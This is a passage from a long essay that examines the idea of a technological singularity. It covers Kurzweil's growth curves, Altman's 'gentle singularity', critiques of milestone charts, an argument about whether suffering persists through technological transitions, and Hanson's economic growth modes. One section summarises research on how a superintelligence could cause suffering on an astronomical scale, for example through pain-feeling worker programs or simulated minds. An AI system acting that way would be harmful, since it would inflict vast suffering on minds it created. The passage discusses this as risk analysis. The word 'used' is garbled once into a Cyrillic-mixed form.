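Kurzweil knew that slightly different equations would give a true singularity, and the appendix works through several. He rejected them because the data fitted a double exponential, and because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he gives the whole universe a finite capacity of about 10^90 calculations per second. So Kurzweil, the word's best-known advocate, does not use it in the mathematical sense. In his 2006 response, he wrote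 that the metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He doesn't hold the strong version of Vinge's view either, because he thinks people can reason about what lies beyond the horizon even though it is hard to see.

The double exponential also has problems. In Kurzweil's equations, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so the 18-fold rise in effort behind Moore's law should have made growth 18 times as fast. Instead, transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. By 2024 Kurzweil seemed to have moved away from the idea. He told Science Friday that 81 years of computing data made an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means that the doubling time had stayed the same. He was only speaking in an interview, but the difference between exponential and double exponential growth matters a great deal for the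 main objection to his view.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman (2025) began *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He posted the essay on 10 June 2025, about a year before he said that we were in the singularity. He acknowledged that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease, but he thought that the least likely part of the work, the scientific insights behind systems like GPT-4 and o3, was already done.

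Altman's main reason is that people can use AI to do AI research faster. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and adds that it differs from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. Fortune (2025) blurred this distinction by reporting that, according to Altman, humanity had passed the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself", though Altman never defines the horizon.

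Altman describes two other loops. In the first, companies earn money from AI and spend it on more data centres, which run more AI. In the second, robots may build more robots. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre construction becomes automated, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

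These loops don't necessarily make growth faster than exponential. If a million robots took a year to build another million, and the new ones worked at the same speed, there would be about a billion after ten years, but the number would still double only once a year. Reinvesting profits at a steady rate of return also produces only exponential growth. Doubling times would shrink only if the robots built faster or the investments became more profitable, and Altman's research loop is the most likely source of such improvements.

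Altman calls the singularity gentle mainly because of how it would feel. He observes that people were amazed when AI wrote a beautiful paragraph, and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes, meaning the least that anyone expects. He thinks people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, even if whole classes of jobs have disappeared.

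Altman is probably right that people get used to things quickly, but that is little evidence about AI itself. People could get used to slow or fast growth, and to a dangerous technology as well as a safe one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that the default is "for everything to be not fine". Altman's plan begins with solving the alignment problem, so even he doesn't think a good outcome will happen by itself.

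### The same view from every year

Altman writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Almost 20 years earlier, the technology writer Kevin Kelly используed the same fact to object to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that if progress is exponential, people at any date will see a nearly flat past and a nearly vertical future, so they can always conclude that the singularity is about to happen.

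Take a quantity that doubles every year, starting from 1 in 2006.

| Year taken as the present | Level | Five years earlier | One year earlier | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1 | 3% of the present level | 50% | 32 times the present level |
| 2016 | 1,024 | 3% | 50% | 32 times |
| 2026 | 1,048,576 | 3% | 50% | 32 times |

If you scale each graph so that its latest value reaches the top of the page, the three curves are identical. Each seems to start rising about four years before the present, when it passes 5% of its latest value.

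Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. The blogger amitp (2005) pointed out that the knee always appears near the right-hand edge of the graph. He quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's observation that if you plot the graph again five years later, the knee will have moved forward by five years. An S-curve has a knee in a fixed place because its position can be measured relative to the curve's ceiling. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) puts it no higher than about 13% of the way up. But locating the knee this way requires accepting that growth will level off and knowing roughly where.

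Kelly's objection depends on the doubling time staying constant. If the doubling time is shrinking, anyone who kept records could tell one period from another by its growth rate. On the curve that Kurzweil fitted, computing improved 28-fold in the decade after 1950 and would improve 450-fold in the decade after 2000. On a hyperbola, an observer who knew the shape of the curve could calculate the date of the singularity from the current doubling time.

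So the objection is decisive against anyone who argues that the singularity must be near because the curve is steep. It applies to the straight line that Kurzweil described in 2024, and to Altman's "one smooth curve" if he means an exponential. But it doesn't refute the claim that doubling times are getting shorter, which has to be checked by measurement. Even if they are, a double exponential doesn't single out a date. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the doubling time falls below a year in 2015 and below six months in 2072, and there is no special reason to call either date the singularity.

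Kurzweil replied to Kelly that a curve's level matters as well as its shape. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. When the internet later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve looked the same on a logarithmic graph, but the growth changed far more people's lives.

This is a good reply. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil tells of a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and his fish are dead. No day is special on the curve, but one day is special for the fish, because the lake has a fixed size. (The size of the lake also stops the growth, so the story suits Modis as well as Kurzweil.)

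Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on a threshold of this sort, a billion-fold increase in intelligence. The figure is arbitrary, but if intelligence rose in proportion to computing per dollar on his curve, a threshold a thousand times lower would make the date only about seven years earlier. The assumption that intelligence rises in proportion to computing is much more doubtful than the choice of threshold.

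When Kelly reissued his essay, a reader objected that a smooth change can cause a sudden one, as when water warms steadily and then boils. Kelly agreed and admitted that he had conflated this kind of transition with an intelligence explosion. He wrote that one could happen "any day now", long before the singularity.

### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for an acceleration older than computers is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line.

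The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a line, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot continue into the future. Kurzweil was right about the mathematics, but this means the chart cannot support a forecast and is at most evidence that change has sped up in the past.

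Kelly claimed that if the chart had been drawn in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. This isn't quite right. Suppose the milestones happened 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before 2000. Each gap is half the time that was left until 2000, so a chart drawn in that year shows a straight line. Someone drawing it in 1800 from the same list would see a gap of 400 years followed by one of 200, and could work out that the gaps were closing in on 2000. To get a singularity in 1800, they would have to add recent events that a person in 2000 would leave out.

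People probably do choose milestones in this way. Becker argues that Kurzweil has mistaken a logarithmic view of history for an exponential trend. We know many people from this century and the last, fewer from the 18th, and hardly any from the 12th, although the earlier centuries may have had just as much worth remembering. Suppose important inventions had always arrived at a steady rate, but an invention's chance of getting onto a list was inversely proportional to its age. The list would have as many entries from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, or from 1,000 to 10,000. The gaps between entries would grow in proportion to their age, producing Kurzweil's straight line even though the rate of invention had never increased.

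As examples of the selection, Becker also notes that the biological milestones mostly follow the branch of evolution that led to humans, as if humans were its goal. The technological ones leave out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table and the railway, and almost everything from outside Eurasia.

Kurzweil had anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He combined 15 lists of key events from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and still found the trend. Modis, a physicist, then merged the lists into 28 milestones and got much the same result. Combining lists removes individual authors' quirks but not a bias they share, and all of these authors were looking back from about the same date.

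Forgetting does not explain all of the acceleration. Kremer's finding that population growth sped up does not depend on anyone's choice of inventions, and computer speed per dollar doesn't depend on it much either. So there is good evidence that some important things sped up enormously, but the milestone chart adds little to that evidence and is a poor guide to the shape of the curve.

Modis himself came to doubt the singularity. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he returned to his milestones with 20 more years of data. An exponential trend had predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he thought none had appeared. An S-curve put the next at around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. His test of the forecast has the same weakness as the chart, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. Historians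 may yet decide that the advances in neural networks during those years were one.

### An event without a threshold

Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that the singularity is "not a discrete event", but that alone is no reason to give up the word. Nobody can name the day when the Industrial Revolution began, yet historians can compare growth before and after it. A singularity could likewise lack an exact date, as long as growth rates differed before and after it. A steady exponential doesn't meet this looser standard, because its percentage growth rate is always the same. If Hanson is right that economic history consists of long steady phases with fairly abrupt changes between them, those changes would meet it.

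A long acceleration is harder to classify. Growth is faster in later periods, but if change has been speeding up since life began, almost every period was the fastest up to that point. Something else has to set the latest one apart, such as a merger with machines or a level of ability that nobody had reached before.

Altman needs a threshold more than Kurzweil does, because he says we have already crossed one, and a smooth exponential has no threshold. His essay comes closest to giving one when it says that progress would "obviously be quite different" if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year. That would be a tenfold speed-up, which someone could try to measure. In June 2025, Altman had heard from scientists that AI had made them two or three times as productive.

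## The argument that technological transitions leave suffering unchanged

If AI let people do ten years of research in one, they might still be just as miserable as before. Some people conclude that no advance in technology deserves to be called a singularity, because suffering has persisted through all the earlier ones. This argument has no standard text. The version below is a reconstruction from claims that people usually make separately:

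1. A singularity would be a break in what matters most.
2. Suffering is what matters most, or a large part of it.
3. Farming, industry and computing left suffering unchanged.
4. Superintelligence would be another transition of the same kind, so it would leave suffering unchanged too.
5. So the arrival of superintelligence would not be a singularity.

In online debates about AI forecasts, some people argue that human experience has barely changed since the Roman Empire because people get used to whatever they have. They accept that incomes, lifespans and machines have changed, but think these changes are superficial. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a fuller case in *Sapiens*. He asks whether humanity's growing power has reduced suffering in the world, and answers that it often did nothing for individual people and usually made other animals miserable. In NPR's *We Went From Hunter-Gatherers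 To Space Explorers, But Are We Happier?* (2015), he said that people are extremely good at gaining power but not at turning it into happiness.

Harari still thinks we may be approaching a "new singularity", beyond which concepts like "me", "you", love and hate will be irrelevant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expects suffering to continue. He writes in *The End of Suffering?* that it will be with us "even after a hypothetical technological singularity", which assumes that a singularity could happen without ending suffering. So the two writers who come closest to the argument both use "singularity" in a way that conflicts with the argument's first premise.

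### Three meanings of "unchanged"

When people say suffering is unchanged, they may mean that it still exists, that the average person suffers as much as before, or that the total amount is the same. Suppose people suffer seriously for an average of two hours a day, and the population then grows from 1 billion to 10 billion.

| | People | Average per person per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
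| Before | 1 billion | 2 hours | 2 billion hours |
| After, with the same average | 10 billion | 2 hours | 20 billion hours |
| After, with the same total | 10 billion | 12 minutes | 2 billion hours |
| After, with suffering almost gone | 10 billion | 3.6 seconds | 10 million hours |

Suffering exists in every row, even the last, where average suffering has fallen by 99.95%. If the population grows tenfold and the average stays the same, total suffering also grows tenfold. So the average and the total can both stay constant only if the population does.

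According to Socrethics, a website of essays on ethics, the human population was probably below one million for most of the past 200,000 years. It is now over 8 billion. If average suffering per person had never changed, total human suffering at any moment would now be more than 8,000 times what it was for most of prehistory.

The claim about Rome also confuses what an experience is like with how often people have it. Losing a child probably felt much the same to a Roman parent as it does to a parent today, but far fewer parents now go through it.

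### Do people return to a set point?

The best evidence for a constant average comes from research on the hedonic set point, the level of well-being people tend to return to after good or bad events. Harari compares it to an air-conditioning system that returns a room to the same temperature after every heatwave or snowstorm. One person's mood might swing between 6 and 10 on a ten-point scale and settle at 8, while another's swings between 3 and 7 and settles at 5. On this view, a Parisian banker who pays off a penthouse is no happier than a medieval peasant who finishes a mud hut. Harari attributes the view to biologists and then questions it, because happiness may also depend on whether people find their lives meaningful.

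Much of the evidence comes from twins. In *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen (1996) analysed well-being questionnaires from several thousand middle-aged twins born in Minnesota. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.44, while those of fraternal twins, who share about half as much of their genetic variation, correlated at 0.08. They also retested a smaller group after about ten years. People's first and second scores correlated at about 0.5. One identical twin's first score correlated with the other twin's second at about 0.4, or 80% as high. They concluded that genes explain around 80% of the differences in people's long-run well-being. Income, education and marriage each explained at most 3%. They suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, though Lykken later took this back.

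The comparison with height works against the argument. Genes explain about 80% of the differences in height within rich countries too, yet Dutch men are now about 20 centimetres taller on average than they were in the mid-19th century. A twin study can explain why people differ from others of their own time and place, but it can't show whether everyone's level has risen or fallen, because both twins grew up in the same century, with the same vaccines and sewers.

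Studies of major life events test the set point more directly. The most famous is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978). They asked 22 lottery winners, 22 people from the same neighbourhoods and 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.0 for the winners, 3.8 for the neighbours and 3.0 for the accident victims. The winners were hardly happier than their neighbours, but the accident victims were clearly less happy, though happier than most people would have guessed. These figures don't support Harari's claim that over time a lottery win and a debilitating accident have the same effect on happiness.

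Brickman and his colleagues questioned each person only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting. Later researchers used surveys that questioned the same people every year. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled until several years after. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered very little. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite similar findings for widowhood and divorce, whereas the benefits of marriage or a new job fade almost completely.

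Some improvements do last. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won them, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effect on their happiness was smaller.

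People adapt a lot, but not completely, and they seem to adapt least to some of the worst things. Harari himself makes exceptions for poverty, worsening illness and continuous severe pain. Medicine and economic growth have reduced all three, so the set point is a weak reason to think that they left suffering unchanged.

### Does money help?

The economist Richard Easterlin's *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) gives a different reason to doubt that progress makes people happier. It showed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans in general had not become clearly happier between 1946 and 1970, although their incomes had grown a great deal. One explanation is that people judge their lives against other people's, or against expectations that rise with their incomes. Harari applies this to Egypt in 2011, when the average Egyptian was far less likely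 to die of starvation, plague or violence than under the pharaohs. He suggests that Egyptians overthrew their president anyway because they were comparing themselves with contemporary Americans.

In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed Easterlin's finding with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that each doubling of income went with a similar gain in satisfaction. They also found that satisfaction tended to rise as countries grew richer, though the United States was an exception.

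A related dispute was about whether people's day-to-day feelings keep improving as their income rises. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that the improvement stopped at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in a study that questioned people through their phones at random moments. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). For most people, happiness kept rising with income, but for the unhappiest 20% or so it levelled off at about $100,000. The three suggested that money relieves some kinds of misery but can do little about others, such as bereavement or depression.

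The unhappiest fifth matter most to the argument about suffering. Their results fit neither the idea that average happiness stays constant nor the hope that growth alone will make everyone happy. The data show only correlations, though, and cheerful people may find it easier to earn more.

Nobody ran regular surveys of happiness before the 1940s, so we have none for the rise of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Surveys of life satisfaction may also miss suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention research in which people living in slums were satisfied with many parts of their lives, but point out that being satisfied with your life is different from having few negative feelings. For earlier periods, we have to rely on what people went through and guess how much they minded. Harari's view that medieval peasants did not mind wearing dirty shirts is plausible, but it is much less plausible that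 they did not mind toothache.

### What the earlier transitions did

Farming probably made life worse for most people who lived by it. According to Harari, the average peasant worked harder than a forager, ate a poorer diet in which a single crop might supply 90% of the calories, and suffered more from disease and exploitation. If he is right, average suffering rose, and total suffering rose by much more because farming could feed far more people. That is a reason to worry about the next transition, but it doesn't support the claim that transitions leave suffering unchanged.

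Industrialization also began badly for many of the people closest to it. The statistician William Farr's tables for 1841 gave a life expectancy at birth of 45 years in Surrey, which was mostly rural, and 26 in the port of Liverpool. The large gains came later, and Harari writes that child mortality has fallen from 33% to less than 5% over the past two centuries. If each child's risk is independent, parents of five children had an 87% chance of losing at least one at the old rate, and have a 23% chance at a rate of 5%. Parents of two children, a more typical family now, have about a 10% chance.

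Anaesthesia is an even clearer case. Surgery was agony until the middle of the 19th century, and patients could not adapt to the pain of an amputation while it was happening. Power's *The End of Suffering* (2006) recalls that Zurich nevertheless outlawed anaesthesia for a time because the city fathers considered pain a just punishment for original sin, and that a New York medical journal reported a belief that pain was vital to surgery.

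Harari warns against judging the modern world only by the lives of today's middle-class Westerners. Most of the fall in child mortality happened in the 20th century, and between 10 and 50 million people starved to death in China's Great Leap Forward of 1958–61. Sotala and Gloor add that better ships made it possible to carry close to 12 million Africans into slavery. These examples count equally against the idea that technology reliably makes life better and the idea that it makes no difference.

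Computing is the strongest case for the premise. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who called themselves "very happy" stayed at around a third from 1972 until the late 2010s. Over the same period, computers went from specialists' machines to devices that almost everyone carried. This is good evidence that computing did not transform the average mood in one rich country, where most people already had enough food and modern medicine.

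The claim that total suffering has stayed constant is much harder to defend if we count animals. Sotala and Gloor cite a United Nations estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, excluding fish, or nearly ten for every person alive. Most were chickens, which farmers usually kill at about six weeks old, so the number alive at any moment was smaller. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that we should regard at least all vertebrates as capable of pain. Harari writes that if even a tenth of what animal-rights activists say is true, industrial farming may be the greatest crime in history.

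Farms have replaced wild habitats, where most animals die young from hunger or predators, so total suffering may have risen less than it seems. Nobody has good figures for suffering in the wild, so the total may even have fallen. But there is no reason to expect the suffering added by farming to equal the suffering removed from the wild.

### Would scarcity always return?

Aaronson's argument is about the future, so it does not depend on this record. A student had written to him, afraid that the Singularity would abolish suffering and make life pointless. Aaronson replied that there was little danger of that, drawing on the economist Thomas Malthus. However many resources there are, a population will grow exponentially until they are scarce again, and scarcity causes fighting, deprivation and suffering. Aaronson thinks this applies to permanent university jobs, to any extraterrestrials and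 to the distant future after a singularity.

Even an infinite universe might not help. Sune Jakobsen observed in a comment on the post that nothing can travel faster than light, so the resources within reach grow only as a power of time. Between 1,000 and 2,000 years after it started spreading, a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would reach eight times as much space, while a population growing by 1% a year would become about 21,000 times larger.

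If resources increase tenfold and the population grows by the same factor, the average person ends up as poor as before, but there are ten times as many poor people. The Malthusian argument that average suffering stays constant therefore implies that total suffering increases.

Human populations have also stopped behaving as Malthus expected, because people had fewer children as they got richer. But this may not reassure us about minds that run on computers, because someone could copy them in minutes. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's worry that, in a competitive economy of such minds, anxious or unhappy workers might be the most productive. Hanson expects these minds to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor note that this depends on whether happiness and productivity happen to coincide.

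In another comment on Aaronson's post, Kaj Sotala questioned whether scarcity has to cause suffering. Hunger is unpleasant for minds like ours, but it might be possible to build a mind that feels mildly good when it is starving and wonderful when it is fed. Such a mind would still have a reason to look for food.

### Changing the brain instead of the surroundings

Sotala took this idea from David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pearce accepts much of the evidence behind the third premise. He told Power that improving people's surroundings could not permanently reset their level of well-being, and that there would be suffering even in a new Garden of Eden. But he thinks drugs or gene therapy could reset that level by changing the brain.

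If Pearce is right, the fourth premise is doubtful. Suppose an air-conditioned room has stayed at 20 degrees through every storm. You can reasonably expect it to stay at 20 degrees through the next one, but you can't infer what will happen if somebody changes the thermostat setting. Farming, industry and computing mostly changed people's surroundings. A technology that changed the set point would be different, and the more firmly the set point now controls well-being, the more such a technology would matter. Anaesthesia already works this way for one kind of suffering, since it makes surgery bearable by acting on the patient's nervous system without changing the surgery itself.

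In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce expects parents first to choose embryos with genes for a happier temperament, and adults later to edit their own genes. Some people already feel no pain because of mutations in a gene called SCN9A, so at least one kind of suffering is not inevitable for humans. Pearce once thought the slower of these changes would take hundreds or thousands of years. In his July 2026 essay *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS*, he writes that AI could in principle bring the whole project within reach later this century, although he remains pessimistic about timescales.

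Removing suffering safely would be difficult. Pain makes us pull our hands away from hot stoves, and Bostrom told Power that anyone who removed it would need something else to do its job. Emotions such as sadness and jealousy have functions too, and he recommended going slowly. He still thought that abolishing all suffering on Earth was feasible in the long term, if people were wise enough. Genes can also have several effects. Pearce describes mice that learned better after scientists gave them extra copies of a gene but also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. The genetic influence on human well-being is spread over many variants with tiny effects, so nobody yet knows how to select for well-being reliably.

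In Power's article, the psychiatrist Bruce Charlton objected that a society of perfectly happy people would probably lose out to one whose citizens sacrificed their happiness for wealth or status. Pearce replied that happy people are usually more assertive and harder to dominate, and that low-ranking rats given Prozac stop letting others push them around. Charlton accepted that happy people can be very driven, but still thought that a society that tuned its citizens for drive would beat one that tuned them for happiness. His argument is close to Aaronson's, but relies on competition between societies instead of population growth. It is probably the best reason to doubt that people would use the technology as Pearce hopes.

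But the fourth premise fails if superintelligence makes it much easier to alter the brain mechanisms that produce suffering, whether or not Pearce is right about universal bliss. The history of farming and industry would then be a poor guide to how much people suffer, even if some people refused the treatment or used it badly.

### Far more suffering, or far less

Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could change the amount of suffering in either direction. They define a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far.

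Sotala and Gloor describe several ways a superintelligence could cause suffering on a vast scale. It might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour, which seems to be why it evolved. It might also study psychology by simulating people in enough detail for them to be conscious, and then delete them. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them suffered severely, that would be 10^16 suffering minds, more than a million times the present human population.

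But a superintelligence that controlled the world and cared about suffering could prevent almost any such outcome. It could also deal with problems that persist mainly because people fail to cooperate. Sotala and Gloor give the example of 795 million people going hungry while a third of all food goes to waste.

West's *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017) gives a reason to expect improvement. In Sotala and Gloor's summary, West thinks people are "not evil, just lazy" and tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want. Few of them want animals to suffer, so factory farming should disappear once growing meat from cells is cheaper. *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* rejects the general claim that progress favors kinder methods. The history of farming gives the paper some support. Factory farms replaced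 gentler methods because they were more efficient. West's argument is persuasive where a kinder method is already close to being cheaper, but it can't establish that the cheapest method will usually be kind.

Much of this depends on whether software can suffer. Pearce believes that digital computers are "zombies" with no experience, however intelligent they become. If he is right, even a galaxy full of software would contain no suffering. Sotala and Gloor treat the requirements for consciousness as a major open question. But even on Pearce's view, a superintelligence could greatly affect the humans and animals that can suffer. Vinge compared its arrival to the rise of humans among the other animals, and human dominance has caused suffering for animals such as chickens.

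### Was the word ever about welfare?

People who use "singularity" for an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon can reject the first premise. Good and Vinge defined their ideas by what machines or minds could do, and neither definition included a change in suffering. Chalmers thought an explosion might raise scientific ability without raising happiness. Pearce, who cares about suffering more than almost anyone else in this debate, also doesn't treat a change in well-being as enough for a singularity. He writes that a rise in intelligence and well-being over hundreds or thousands of years would be a "momentous discontinuity" but "not a Biosingularity", apparently because it would be too slow.

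A defender of the argument can use "singularity" to mean a break in welfare, but then the disagreement with Good is only about the word. Both could expect AI systems to become thousands of times more capable while people stay as sad as they are now, but only one would call this a singularity. They would disagree about the future only if one of them also expected the machines to make people happier, as Altman does.

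The second premise also has a weakness. If suffering is only a large part of what matters, a break in another part, such as knowledge, freedom or survival, might be enough for a singularity. The conclusion follows only if nothing else matters enough for a break in it to count. That view has the awkward consequence that human extinction would be a singularity for our species, because it would end human suffering, but people living for a thousand years with the same average mood would not.

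Which premise is the weakest depends on what "unchanged" means.

| Meaning of "unchanged" | Weakest premise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering still exists | The second | The third premise is true, but what matters is how much suffering there is, and a fall of 99.95% would matter enormously even if some remained |
| The average is constant | The third, then the fourth | Farming probably raised the human average and modern medicine lowered it, and a technology that altered the brain would not be like the earlier ones |
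| The total is constant | The third | The human population has grown several thousandfold, and people now raise and kill tens of billions of animals a year |

The argument is easier to defend if it is limited to AI that only gives people in rich countries better software and more income. Computing did little to improve Americans' average mood, and this kind of AI might not do much more. That is a reasonable forecast for the early years of a slow takeoff, before AI has changed medicine or the brain.

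## Replacing the word with measurable definitions of takeoff

If one person uses "singularity" for a break in human welfare and another uses it for machines that design better machines, no fact about AI can settle their argument. One solution is to stop using the word. In 1997, Bostrom was still trying to keep it by reserving it for the acceleration. But in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) complained that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those senses were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead.

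Bostrom also wanted to keep his argument separate from growth curves. He thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously than graphs of world output, which persuade some people that another great leap is coming. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly listed claims associated with the singularity that they did not defend in their survey of the intelligence explosion. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, people who work on AI alignment no longer use the word much.

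The philosopher Max More, an early transhumanist, kept the word but took it apart. In More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he described three singularities:

- a prediction horizon, which might have a fixed date or might move as we approach it
- an AI singularity, in which superintelligence follows human-level AI immediately and people have no guaranteed place
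- a surge, in which technology transforms human life quickly but without a jump, and the rate of change comes nowhere near infinity

Max More expected the surge, probably around the middle of this century, but not the AI singularity. He thought the name still fit because the surge would be very short by historical standards, and because people today would find life after it largely incomprehensible.

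He also worried about the word's effect on its enthusiasts. Some advocates of much longer lives had apparently stopped exercising and eating well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. More called such people "Passive Singularitarians" and thought a singularity with a definite date was especially likely to attract them. Kurzweil also disliked passivity, but his suggestion that people might have an instinct for salvation precisely in order to anticipate the Singularity probably did not reassure anyone who shared More's worry.

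More returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. Among other questions, he asked whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, which is impossible to ask if one word means all three.

### Keeping one word for linked events

The best reason to keep the word "singularity" is that the events it refers to may happen together, because each helps to cause the next. AI that does research could speed up AI progress, which could speed up the economy, which would make the future harder to foresee. "The Industrial Revolution" is a similar label for steam engines, factories, growing cities and faster growth, and historians find it useful even though they argue about its dates.

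Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends the word "singularity" with examples from the 19th-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets fire to a forest. At such a "singular point", a tiny push determines which valley the rock falls into, so nobody can predict the result. The lesson is that people should act while they can still influence events.

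That lesson is sensible even if the parts share one name, but a forecast needs separate names for them. Someone who gives a date for "the singularity" has to say which event in the chain they are dating, because the events could be decades apart. Marcus complained in 2026 that people were announcing the singularity without defining it. Several writers have proposed definitions that would address his complaint, though they measure very different things.

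### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson defines a singularity by the growth of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models estimates of world output over the past two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. The economist Brad DeLong compiled most of the estimates.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
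|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | 144 times |
| A fourth, if it is similar | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | unknown | 144 to 246 times |

Hanson's model can date industry as late as 2020 because it lets an old mode and a new one overlap. Farming took over sharply from foraging because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming complemented each other, so that change was much more gradual. In this model the world is still partway through it, which is why output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

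In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson called the Industrial Revolution "an event worthy of the name 'singularity'" and counted farming as an earlier one. By his definition, at least two singularities have already happened, and nothing became infinite in either.

Hanson thought that AI was the most likely cause of another singularity. An invention that improves one sector can't transform the whole economy, because each sector is only a small part of it. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that replaced most human labour would affect nearly everything. Hanson's singularity could therefore happen without Good's ultraintelligent machine, as long as machines as capable as people were cheap and quick to make.

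Hanson forecast in the magazine that the economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month". That range doesn't quite follow from the figures beside it. Growth 60 to 250 times as fast as a 15-year doubling would give doublings of about three weeks to three months. A week to a month is roughly right only if you start from the 6.3-year doubling in his earlier paper, which the economy had not reached. Hanson also wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the article's opening was too bold. The opening says he expects a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the earlier ones, whereas his last draft said only that one "may" come.

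Hanson's preferred model of growth modes fit the past with an average error of 1.7%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better. He also tested it by using only data up to 1900 to predict the next century. It predicted a 22-fold increase in output, when the actual increase was 37-fold, because it put the dominance of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. A simpler version, which added four exponentials together, predicted a 35-fold increase. Hanson concluded that the model's estimates of growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

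Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a different pattern in DeLong's estimates. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long output took to double, starting in the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This looks like one long acceleration rather than a series of switches between steady growth modes. If Christiano is right, Hanson's earlier singularities were just parts of that acceleration.

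But the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next has taken longer. This slowdown fits neither model well, because growth in Hanson's preferred model also keeps speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. The earliest figures are too uncertain to show which model is better.

### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length how AI would overtake people. Both expected very fast change eventually. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky expected the change to be sudden and local, with one AI system improving itself far beyond any other. Hanson expected it to be more gradual and to spread through the economy.

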